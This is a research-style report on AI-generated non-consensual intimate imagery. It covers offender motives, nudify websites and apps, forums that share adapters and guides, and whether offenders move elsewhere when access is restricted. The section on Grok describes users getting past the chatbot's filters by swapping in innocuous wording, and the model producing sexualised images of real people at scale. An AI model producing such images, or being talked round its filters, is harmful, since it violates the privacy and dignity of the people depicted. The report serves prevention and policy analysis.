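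However, some evidence of motive does not depend on the offender's word. One example is the audience. Someone who wants a laugh needs people who will find the picture funny, whereas someone who wants revenge looks for people whose opinion matters to the target. A joke is therefore a plausible reason for sharing a picture with stag-party guests but not with a former partner's daughter. Victims also sometimes accept that the offender was joking. One woman thought the man had meant a stupid joke and had not been trying to destroy her, although Flynn and colleagues suggest that victims may play down harm to cope. In the survey, about a quarter of sharers admitted wanting to destroy a reputation, so at least some people with hostile motives will admit them in a questionnaire.

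A man who says "It was a joke" may mean that he wanted to make his friends laugh, which is a reason for acting, or that the picture did no harm, which is an excuse. He may sincerely believe both. The excuse can also come before the act. In Sykes and Matza's theory, it weakens the rule against the act and so makes the act possible.

The man who made the stag-party pictures, for example, had also passed around real nude pictures of women. He said he did that for attention and praise and to be "one of the boys", and he described the fakes as another way of performing for the same crowd. In both cases he wanted approval, and the joke was one way to get it. An offender who says he did it "for fun" therefore probably had an audience in mind, but he may still have wished the target harm.

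### What each motive predicts

None of these studies followed offenders over time or tested a warning on them, so the predictions below are inferences from what offenders and victims said.

| Motive | Persistence | Choice of target | Sharing | Response to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Low, unless another motive takes over | Anyone whose photo is to hand | Optional | Likely to stop |
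| Approval from friends | Lasts while friends respond well | Someone the group knows or wants to see | Essential, often in a private chat | May stop if it makes the joke look risky or cruel |
| Sexual gratification | Ranges from one lapse to a habit | Someone he finds attractive, often a friend | Often none | May work on a guilty user, less on a habitual one |
| Causing harm | High while the anger lasts | One particular person | To the target's family, colleagues or contacts | Little effect if it only describes the harm |
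| Money | High while it pays | Anyone who might pay | Begins with a threat | Little effect |

A warning can tell offenders about the law, which many seem not to know. Few of those whom Mortreux and colleagues interviewed knew that they had broken it. One had not known that threatening to share an image could be an offence even if he never sent it. Most of those who had shared pictures of identifiable people said they would not do it again, but some participants expected to go on sharing intimate images even after learning about the law. One man who had sent a friend a video of his then wife had suspected that it might be illegal, but he put the chance of the video spreading at "slim to nil", so to be deterred he would have needed a reason to think that someone would find out.

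The vengeful offenders in the Australian interviews understood the harm and intended it, but they still cared about consequences. The man who created the false dating profiles avoided pictures that anyone could trace to him. The man who used the workplace chat groups had thought about posting to pornography sites to damage his former partner's career, but decided against it. Such men would learn nothing new from a message that the picture will hurt someone. They might hesitate if told that the service keeps records and can identify its users, though they might also move to a service that keeps no records.

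Motives can also change between making an image and sharing it. Even participants who gave another main reason said that curiosity played a part. One, who used AI tools at work and knew how powerful they could be, brought that interest to the online group that edited the woman's pictures. If he had only been curious, a refusal when he first tried a tool might have stopped him. But once the group was involved, up to 20 people could make the edits, and stopping one would not have stopped the rest.

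## How offenders obtain tools, and who supplies them

People without technical skill can get synthetic NCII by uploading a photograph to a hosted nudify tool or by asking for it on an online forum. Nudify tools are commercial and draw tens of millions of visitors a month. The forums are far smaller, but their members make images on request and share the adapters and instructions that let people make images on their own computers.

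### Finding a nudify tool

The 24 young creators in Thorn's survey said they had found tools through social media, search engines and app stores. The sample is too small to show which of these channels matters most.

Web traffic gives a larger sample. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, although the number of people must be lower because someone who tries three sites is counted three times. The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in three months.

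| How visitors arrived | Visits, December 2025 to February 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

Direct visitors type the address, use a bookmark or follow a link that leaves no record, such as one in a private message. Many are probably returning users, so their visits don't show how they first found the site. If a man follows one advertisement and then comes back nine times from a bookmark, advertising accounts for a tenth of his visits but is how he found the site. Social media and advertisements therefore probably bring in more new users than the table suggests.

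Sites also vary widely around this average. In January 2025, one nudify site got 90% of its traffic from Instagram advertisements, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Ads Send This Nudify Site 90 Percent of Its Traffic*. When Instagram's owner, Meta, removed the advertisements, the site's operators bought new ones through other pages with invented profiles.

Most of the social media visitors came from mainstream platforms. YouTube sent 1.82 million visits to the ten sites and X sent 1.3 million, while Discord, a chat service that earlier research had described as an entry point, sent fewer than 50,000. ISD found YouTube videos promoting nudify tools, and search results that led to articles ranking them. Gibson and colleagues had used the same kind of article in 2024 to choose sites for their study. They started with lists from campaigning organisations and needed only three articles before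 they stopped finding new sites.

Meta prohibits ads for nudify tools, but its platforms carried more than 25,000 of them in 2025, according to *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* by Indicator, a publication about online deception. Indicator found at least 11,000 more in 2026 (*Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*). Of these, 5,909 promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already told Meta about. A few buyers can place a large share of the ads. Campaigners linked 210 Facebook pages to a single Chinese advertising agency, and 43 of those pages had run more than 7,600 ads for nudify apps (The Next Web, 2026). However, the number of ads overstates the number of working tools, because some ads led to services that never delivered an image and were probably scams.

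Young people may not need advertisements to find these tools. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 on a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many already knew how to reach these services through messaging apps or by going directly to the websites. More than half of the teenagers said they had used a nudify tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else. That figure includes images they made of themselves, so it is not a rate of offending. It is also so far above the 2% in Thorn's survey that the two groups of researchers must have surveyed very different teenagers or asked very different questions.

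### What the app stores let through

Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps. In March 2026, ISD could still easily find them in both companies' stores by searching for the usual terms. By June, the same searches no longer returned them.

Four months later, a wider search found plenty of nudify apps. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and switched on parental controls for one account in each pair. Its researchers then searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Both stores blocked the most obvious terms, including "nudify" and "deepfake", but ordinary terms such as "AI photo editor" and "face swap" led to apps that would undress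 the woman in the picture or put her into a sexual video.

The test accounts could download 135 such apps in total. Parental controls made little difference, because both stores base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, and many developers had rated their apps as suitable for children. Both stores also showed the boy advertisements for nudify apps. Apple tightened its rules three days after the group asked for comment, and Google suspended apps and restricted more search terms. Apps that the companies removed kept working on the test phones.

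The Tech Transparency Project adds that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. These totals cover all uses of the apps, so they include people who downloaded a photo editor to brighten holiday pictures if the editor would also undress a person on request. The apps averaged about 41 million downloads and $29 million in revenue, which suggests that the list includes some very popular general-purpose editors. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions an earlier count of 38 nudify apps with 483 million downloads, to which the same caution applies.

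The figures still suggest that a great many people have already installed an app that would undress someone in an image on request, whether or not they know it. The 135 apps probably include both tools built for this purpose and ordinary editors whose developers never added a working block. Both types are equally useful to someone who wants such an image, but only the developers of ordinary editors could block sexual requests and keep most of their business.

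Some developers hide what their apps do. AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, investigated a network of them, and the magazine WIRED reported the findings on 2 November 2026. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes one app in Google's store that offered to change people's hairstyles and clothes. Anyone who installed it from the store saw only those functions, but people who arrived through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could see different screens, loaded from a website, that offered to make sexual images. WIRED found another app, which was disguised as a pet portrait maker.

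This disguise is meant to deceive the stores' reviewers. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it checked them and the developers had changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive deepfake tools* (2026) also reports. The Tech Transparency Project's testers found their apps through store searches, so they probably missed the hidden screens, and the two investigations may have found largely different apps.

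News outlets have reported that the network includes more than 400 apps and websites. According to 林, the precise figure is 444 app records, which AI Forensics found by following links between the websites' settings. These apps were never all on sale at once. On 11 September 2026, Google's store listed 27 of them and Apple's listed 21, together about a ninth of the total. AI Forensics also identified more than 84,000 advertisements fitting the network's pattern on Meta's platforms since January. This is far more than Indicator counted, but AI Forensics matched advertisements partly by their wording, so some may have promoted only the harmless functions.

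### From photograph to image

The study by Gibson and colleagues shows most clearly what happens once someone has found a website. In July 2024 they went through 20 nudify sites as a new customer would, recording each screen from the home page to the deletion of the account. Two researchers examined the first ten sites separately and agreed closely, and one of them then examined the rest. The team uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give these operators a picture of any real person. Their findings therefore cover what the sites promised, which may be better than what customers received.

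Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women, and 17 showed women in various states of nudity as soon as the home page loaded. Fourteen asked visitors at some point to confirm that they were 18 or older. Ten stated in their terms of service that the person in the photograph must have consented, but only seven mentioned consent anywhere a customer was likely to see it. Seven required the person pictured to be an adult, but said so only in their terms of service.

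Registration was quick. Twelve sites let people sign in with a Google account, and four required no login to make an image. The customer then uploaded a photograph and chose what to do with it. Eighteen sites offered to undress the person automatically, nine could also show her in a sexual act, and five could put her in other clothes, such as lingerie. On one site, customers could hire a human "expert" to use AI tools for them.

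None of these steps requires skill, and the checks depend on the customer's honesty. ISD found little improvement in 2026, even in Britain, where the law has required effective age checks on pornographic sites since July 2025. Of 163 sites accessible in Britain, two verified visitors' ages, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 did not ask about age.

Most sites give new users one to five free images. After that, an image typically costs 10 to 50 cents in prepaid credits, or users can subscribe for about $10 to $20 a month. A student who wants one fake nude of a classmate may therefore never have to pay. Fees are more likely to affect people who make images regularly.

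Operators nevertheless depend most visibly on other companies for payment. ISD found the code or logos of well-known payment firms on many of the 181 sites, but did not test whether these payment options worked. On the 28 sites it examined closely, many card payments went through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a bank or card company to recognise the seller. At least four of the 28 accepted the messaging app Telegram's currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google can therefore handle money spent on nudify tools even after removing such apps from sale.

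Operators also use ordinary web services. Mantzarlis (2025) and the investigator Santiago Lakatos reviewed 85 nudify websites for *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. They found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and that Google's sign-in service worked on 53. They estimated that the entire website-based nudify trade was worth up to $36 million a year.

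This upper estimate is about a hundredth of the $3.9 billion that the 135 apps earned. The two figures cover different products and periods, but the gap is another reason to think that most of the apps' revenue came from other uses. At $10 a purchase, $36 million a year would be 300,000 purchases a month. Even if sales had tripled by early 2026, there would be only slightly more than two purchases for every 100 monthly visitors to ISD's 181 sites. Most visitors evidently pay nothing, and while some of them will have used the free images, others will only have looked, so revenue is a poor guide to how many pictures the sites produce.

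### How the forums work

To study the other way of getting images, Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from an ongoing series of threads on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people make and discuss synthetic NCII. They also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums devoted to sexual AI content. Both sets cover 9 June to 21 November 2025. The researchers read only the text and did not view the images.

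Two of the researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, noting what each comment did and what resources it mentioned. They then used software to label the rest and checked its accuracy on 200 comments that had not been used to develop it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.92 for resources, 0.85 for people's roles and 0.68 for their actions. Most of its errors were omissions, so many of the counts below are probably too low.

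People on 4chan could play several roles, even in one comment. In about 29% of comments, they acted as makers, who post images and sometimes take requests. In 1.3% (3,659 comments), they acted as what Medeiros and colleagues call educators, who share resources or answer technical questions. Most comments contained general talk, including praise for other people's images. Named accounts wrote only 4% of the comments, so it is impossible to tell how many people played each role.

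About 12% of the comments mentioned a resource, most often an adapter or model. Other resources included photo collections for training adapters, hardware advice, and guides to the whole process. People who started new threads usually linked to the same guides, so newcomers could find them without asking. The researchers found 156 adapters through these guides, which imitated 141 famous women and no men. The forum's users did not run everything on their own computers. Grok, which runs on its developer's servers, accounted for about an eighth of all mentions of models.

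The 4chan users had a low opinion of commercial nudify tools. When someone shared an adapter, 90% of the reactions were positive, but when someone linked to a nudify product, 30% were negative. Reddit users were mainly interested in these products. The researchers searched Reddit for the names of 54 products and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned at least one, only one of which used the word "consent".

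Most of the Reddit posts were advertisements by customers. Many nudify tools run referral schemes, in which a customer shares a personal link and earns free credits when someone else uses it to join or buy. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a nudify tool, 1,021 shared a referral link at least once, but they did so only 2.4 times on average. Few people noticed posts by unknown promoters, so many promoters put their links under someone else's popular post. One such post attracted 380 further replies containing referral links. Some of the accounts posting links were probably automated. Others belonged to people who had agreed to click on each other's links, and whose posts also advertised the tools to everyone else.

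Referral credits make a fee less of a barrier, because a customer who has used up his free images can earn more by recruiting someone else instead of paying. More than a quarter of the promoters advertised several tools, so loyalty to one product does not explain their behaviour. Promoters need no technical skill, and the operator rewards them with images that cost almost nothing to make.

### Asking for an image

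Asking for images on 4chan rarely seemed to work. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%) received a direct reply containing an image or another resource. They suggest that failed requests may push people to learn to make images themselves or to use commercial nudify tools.

Cui and colleagues found a much higher rate on another 4chan board, one for requests. They counted a request as answered if a sexual image of the same person appeared anywhere in the thread, using face recognition to find matches.

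| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A running thread on a general 4chan board | A 4chan board for requests |
| Period | 165 days in 2025 | 41 days in early 2026 |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| What counts as an answer | A direct reply with an image or resource | A matching image anywhere in the thread |
| Requests answered | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| Celebrity requests | 6,098 | 4,261 |
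| Requests for other people | 190 | 12,615 |

The wider definition must explain some of the gap, since a maker may post the finished picture without replying to the requester. It could also produce false matches, for example when someone requests a famous actress and another user happens to post a picture of her. Such coincidences are much less likely for non-celebrities, yet the rate for non-celebrities was still 21.7%, so about one request in five on the request board probably succeeded.

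There are also reasons to doubt the 0.4% figure. The software was weakest at recognising actions, and it would have missed some requests and some answers. The paper reports three successful requests out of 100 to 200 in most months, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 17,702 requests in less than six months. People shared content in more than 111,000 comments in these threads, so images were not scarce. Posters may have preferred to share pictures of their own choosing, or the researchers may have missed many of the pictures that posters made on request.

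Some people who take requests are very prolific. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items, and these accounts produced 20.7% of the synthetic images and videos on the board. One posted 780 in 41 days. Production might be more or less concentrated than this, because 91% of the posts were anonymous and a prolific maker may post both with and without a name.

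Some makers set conditions. One took requests only for Asian people who were not famous. Others said they were more likely to help if the requester gave the woman's name and explained how he knew her. Sharing these details breaches her privacy, in addition to the fake itself. Several makers used their free work to attract paying customers to private chats. Requests peaked when the busiest maker opened a new thread, and Cui and colleagues conclude that he was driving demand. That may be partly true, but a new thread also attracts requests that people would otherwise have posted elsewhere or saved for later.

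### Whether teachers create new offenders

The educators wrote few comments, but they received more replies per comment than people who were asking for images. Medeiros and colleagues also checked whether people had contact with an educator before their first image, though they could do this only for the 391 users who posted under a name. Of these, 172 shared images at some point, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role, usually as participants in general discussion. Forty of these 71 had dealt with an educator before they became makers.

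In one typical exchange, a user asked for advice on training a model, received a guide, thanked the sender and later posted a first image. Medeiros and colleagues take 40 out of 71, or 56%, as evidence that educators help turn onlookers into makers, and propose disrupting educators to reduce the abuse. But we can't tell from this figure whether educators have any effect without knowing how many people had the same contact and never made an image.

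At least 219 of the named users never posted an image during the study, and the paper does not report how many of them had dealt with an educator. The table shows two hypothetical possibilities.

| | 123 of the 219 had contact | 44 of the 219 had contact |
|---|---|---|
| Became makers after contact | 40 of 163 (25%) | 40 of 84 (48%) |
| Became makers without contact | 31 of 127 (24%) | 31 of 206 (15%) |

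In the first case, people who met an educator became makers no more often than people who did not. In the second, people who met an educator became makers three times as often. Everything the researchers published about these users is compatible with both cases.

Even the second result would not prove that the teaching caused the change. Someone who has already decided to make an image is more likely to ask for instructions, so the intention may explain both the contact and the image. Frequent posters also have more chances to meet an educator and to post a picture. A better study would follow people who asked for technical help and compare those who received it with those who got no answer. Both groups wanted to learn, so a difference between them would be harder to explain by motivation. The threads contained 4,975 requests for resources, but most were presumably anonymous, and researchers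 cannot follow an anonymous user over time.

Medeiros and colleagues add that 56% may be a lower bound, since users who were already making images before June 2025 could not appear as converts. Counting them would raise the number of converts above 71, but it could raise or lower the percentage, depending on whether they had learned from educators or taught themselves.

The study may also miss much of the educators' influence, because a person who followed a guide without posting and kept the results private would not appear in the data. Educators may matter a great deal, but the 40 cases are weak evidence of how much.

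### Famous targets and familiar ones

In the threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, people asked for images of celebrities 32 times as often as images of people they knew. Surveys, however, suggest that partners and acquaintances are targeted more often than celebrities.

Part of the explanation is that the photographs needed to train an adapter are easier to find for an actress than for a colleague. An adapter is also worth sharing only if other people want pictures of the same person. On the request board, Cui and colleagues found that the model family for which users shared the most adapters produced 36.4% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities, compared with 18.2% of those of other people. Almost 99% of the adapters built for sexual images of a particular person targeted famous women. A man who wants a picture of his neighbour can use a tool that needs only one photograph,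 and if he uses a nudify site, he leaves no trace on a forum.

The software may have exaggerated the pattern too. It identified the type of target for only about a third of the requests, and a celebrity's name is easier to recognise than a vague reference to a classmate. It also flagged 1,259 comments of all kinds as targeting private individuals, and one user said he had trained adapters on every acquaintance of the kind he wanted to see. But if most requests had targeted acquaintances, missed labels alone would be unlikely to produce a ratio of 32 to 1.

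A forum's customs also affect who is targeted. On the request board, three quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities, even though both boards belong to the same website. Cui and colleagues compare their results with earlier research, in which non-celebrities made up only 4.7% of targets, and conclude that the practice has shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. But some of that earlier research covered a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets, so the comparison cannot show how much behaviour has changed, although the tools have certainly made it easier to target anyone.

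### How a few people equip many

Han and colleagues studied the marketplace MrDeepFakes before it closed in May 2025. Cui and colleagues describe creators there uploading videos of celebrities and charging for custom work. The creators mostly used face-swapping software that required considerable expertise, so few people could make the videos, and everyone else watched them or paid someone to make one. Han and colleagues found a large number of user profiles per video, which is consistent with a large audience around a small group of producers.

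In that system, each new video needed a skilled person's time. Adapters changed this, because once someone has trained an adapter of an actress, anyone with the right software can use it to make as many pictures of her as they like. They still need to install the software and learn to use it, and guides and educators help them do so. On the request board, 17 of the 61 most active named makers also gave practical advice, so some of the people who supplied images were also helping others make their own.

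Nudify tools save even more labour because their developers build the process once, and it then works for any target whose photograph a customer can upload. Even a forum user who makes 780 pictures on request in 41 days produces only about 19 a day. The average site in ISD's study had more than 220,000 visitors a month, and its operator does not have to do anything when a visitor requests an image.

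There are probably fewer skilled teams than products. Five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined sold their best customers access to an API, which lets another program send photographs and receive the results automatically. A buyer could use it to open a new nudify site or bot without knowing how to build or run an image model. ISD also found that small groups of connected operators often ran several sites with shared hosting and branding. People who bring in customers by posting referral links need no technical skill.

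Nobody has shown that the experts on the forums also build the commercial tools, and the operators seldom disclose which models they use. Forum users produce much of their own material with open-weight models, and Cui and colleagues attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images and two thirds of the videos on the request board to two model families. App developers could use the same models without visiting a forum. According to Gangwar, investigators traced the 444 disguised apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong, so the apps look more like the work of an ordinary software business than of hobbyists.

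## What offenders do when access gets harder

Someone who loses access to a tool for making synthetic NCII can give up or look for another one. Criminologists have studied the same choice for decades, mostly among thieves and burglars, and have found that modest obstacles often prevent more crime than they push elsewhere. But most of their evidence comes from crimes on streets and in buildings, and a person with a phone can reach another nudify site in seconds.

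### Displacement and its opposite

The criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational crime prevention at the British Home Office. It changes the setting in which offenders act rather than the offenders themselves. Clarke and Derek Cornish grouped its techniques by whether they make an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, reduce provocation, or remove excuses. Most of these have an equivalent in image generation. A refusal makes the offence harder, and a paid account in the user's own name makes it riskier. A warning that the act is a crime removes the excuse of not knowing.

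The standard objection is displacement, in which a blocked offender turns to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. The opposite effect is called diffusion of benefits. Offences also fall outside the area that a measure covers, for example because offenders overestimate its reach. If a barrier blocks B offences, a share d of them moves elsewhere, and S further offences fail to happen outside the barrier's reach, the net reduction is:

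B × (1 − d) + S

A barrier that blocks 1,000 offences, displaces 30% of them and prevents 50 more elsewhere reduces offences by 750 overall. A barrier can therefore still have a large benefit when some offences are displaced, unless those offences do more harm than the ones it blocked.

In a well-known example from West Germany, police began in 1980 to fine motorcyclists on the spot for riding without a helmet, so anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse risked being stopped unless he had a helmet with him. Pat Mayhew, Clarke and David Elliott found that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose by about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell. Even if every extra car theft was a displaced motorcycle theft, displacement to cars would account for only about 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts.

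In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. They found displacement in 26% of 574 comparisons drawn from these evaluations, and diffusion of benefits in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data to estimate the net effect, displacement tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. But evaluators usually look for displacement in neighbouring streets and can miss a burglar who moves to another town. Research on image abuse has a similar limitation, because an offender who moves from a public forum to a private app is no longer counted in the data.

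### Grok with few barriers

The Grok episode shows what happened when barriers fell and then went back up. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out the sequence. From about April 2025, X users could ask the Grok chatbot's public account to edit a picture, and the account posted the result in the same thread. On 23 and 24 December, Grok's developer, xAI, added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who controls both companies, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

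Several groups then measured what the account posted. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used two AI models to classify 525,000 images for the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, and checked a selection by hand. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that classified a random sample of 20,000 images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares samples from before and after the restrictions. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

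| Dates | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images the account posted | 311,762 |
| 31 December–8 January | All images the account posted | Over 4.4 million |
| 25 December–1 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | About half |
| 1–7 January | Share showing sexualised women | At least 41% |
| 29 December–8 January | Share showing anyone sexualised | About 65% |
| 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
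| 13–14 January | Share showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |

These figures only approximate the amount of NCII, because nobody checked whether the people shown had agreed, and the campaign group counted swimwear images as sexualised. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves. But the categories were broad enough to include most of the abuse, and total output rose fourteenfold in just over a week.

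The button alone cannot explain that rise, because it was already available for most of the nine days before Musk's post. Musk's picture probably mattered more, because it showed millions of people that the function existed and presented undressing someone as a joke that the site's owner enjoyed. Offenders in the Australian interviews described the same encouragement from their friends, on a much smaller scale.

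Some people in the Grok craze had surely used nudify tools before, and they could have produced some of the images. The other five leading sites for such material averaged only 79 new images an hour during Oh's count, so users moving over from them could not account for Grok's 6,700. But that comparison covers only publicly visible images, and nudify sites deliver theirs privately. Many other participants could have found nudify tools with a search for years, but joined in only when the tool was free, in front of them and apparently acceptable.

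The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocuous wording. Someone who replaces one everyday word with another is still an interface-bound offender. xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks beforehand and rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a low risk. It relied on usage limits for people who had not logged in and on its ability to ban the accounts of "bad actors". The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered that many users might generate sexual deepfakes.

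### Grok after the restrictions

On 8 January, xAI limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers and blocked that account from answering requests for sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X announced wider restrictions on digitally undressing real people on 14 January.

According to Computer Weekly, 53% of images in the first sample showed people in minimal attire. If the account had kept posting the same number of images overall, a fall from 53% to under 10% would mean at least 80% fewer such images. Conger and colleagues report that the total also fell significantly, so the decline on X was probably larger.

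The refusals probably had an effect of their own, because a fee that put off all users equally would have cut the number of images without changing the mix, and the mix changed sharply. Alternatively, people who wanted to undress someone may have been less willing to pay than people who wanted other images, in which case the fee deterred offenders in particular.

A craze can also end by itself. By mid-January, governments in several countries had opened investigations, X was suspending accounts, and the novelty had worn off. Output might have fallen by half without any restrictions. Boredom alone is less likely to have cut the share from half to a tenth within two weeks while people kept using the account for other pictures.

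There is much less evidence on where the users went. X's restrictions of 8 January did not apply to Grok's own app, and Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the app was still free the next day. xAI told the Canadian regulator that it extended its blocks to the app and website on 14 January. A day later, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics could still upload a photograph to the website and have Grok put the person in a bikini, according to Matthews (2026). AI Forensics found that the website and app could produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, more explicit than anything on X.

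Output from the app and website is private, and xAI told the regulator that it had no reliable way to count harmful images there. An unknown number of people may therefore have moved from a public tool to a private, more explicit one owned by the same company. Ding and colleagues mention Telegram groups where people use Grok to make synthetic NCII, which suggests that the most committed users had organised themselves.

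The fall in public images did reduce one harm. An image that the chatbot posted under a woman's own photograph reached her and her followers immediately, but an image made in the app reaches nobody else unless the user shares it. Displacement from public to private use can therefore reduce harm even if the number of images stays the same, although the woman may then never learn that the image exists.

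X told Canada's Privacy Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the original number. On 11 June 2026, the Commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken Canadian privacy law and had not shown that their new safeguards worked. The companies refused to suspend the image function but accepted an annual independent audit. By then, xAI had also stopped non-paying users from generating images in the main image section of its website and app.

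Other regulators have yet to rule. Ofcom, the British regulator, had reached the decision stage of its investigation by mid-October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites Reuters findings that Grok made sexualised images even when users said the person had not consented. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December and that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok.

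*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, also compares Grok with other products. It found that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Neither posts its pictures to a public feed, however, so abuse would be harder to see. *Grok'd* also found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse on 7 January, so even a craze that drew in huge numbers of casual users had a core of heavy users.

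### The closure of MrDeepFakes

Deepfake makers have regrouped after losing a forum. Reddit banned its original deepfake forum in early 2018, and MrDeepFakes opened about a week later. Ding and colleagues report that many of the Reddit forum's members moved there. MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. A week earlier, the U.S. House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

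In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, the researchers Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single shock, because the two came too close together to separate. They counted weekly posts on 4chan's request board and on two other sites, which they call Website A and Website B, from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the shock, they built a "synthetic control" for each section devoted to fakes, using ordinary pornography sections of the same site:

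gap in a given week = posts in the fakes section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights w₁, w₂, … are positive and add up to 1. The researchers chose them to keep the gap as close to zero as possible before the shock, so a lasting gap afterwards suggests that something happened to the fakes section alone. They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the shock had hit that section instead. If the fakes section diverges more than all 26 others, the probability of that by chance is 1 in 27, or about 4%.

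| Section | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank by size of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes: posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, fakes: posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities: posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
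| 4chan request board: posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly moved activity to other sites. Their results rule out a large fall on the sites they studied, but it is harder to show that the increase came from MrDeepFakes.

The timing complicates these findings. On Website A, the gap began to open in mid-March, weeks before the vote and around the deadline for websites to assess their risks under British law. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the shock, so part of its surge could be a backlog of requests. With only ten sections to compare, the 4chan result also has a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance.

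The increase was also too large for the former contributors to MrDeepFakes to have produced most of it, unless they began to post far more than before. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts from 1,880 contributors over seven years, or about 134 posts a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, and in the 23 weeks after the vote it gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors than the synthetic control predicted. This holds even though some of the 2,550 are the same people counted again, since anyone who had been silent for two months counted as newly active.

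Better tools could have caused the increase. Image generators improved throughout 2025, which would expand a section for AI fakes but not ordinary pornography sections. That growth would appear in the synthetic control estimate as an effect of the shock. On Website B, the increase appeared only under the tag for AI-generated material, which need not show a real person. Posts tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly, although users may have switched tags.

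The study also follows only people who post, but most people with a profile on MrDeepFakes only watched. Some of them may have stopped when the site closed, and a study of the remaining sites could not detect that.

### Lost adapters and lost credits

In May 2025, Civitai, a large website for sharing image models and adapters, removed those that imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of models, adapters and other resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that sharing may have moved there from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't be used to check whether the summer was busier than the spring. It is also unclear why a reaction to the ban would take two months. A popular new model could have caused the same rise.

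The posts are better evidence than the count. One user wrote in July that the ban had forced members to make new private adapters, and that he could not find any for two of the women he wanted. Displacement had clearly happened, since people were rebuilding what Civitai had deleted, but it was incomplete. Users who could train an adapter could replace a missing one in an evening, but those who could only download them had to wait or ask. The ban would not have affected someone using a nudify tool on a classmate's photo.

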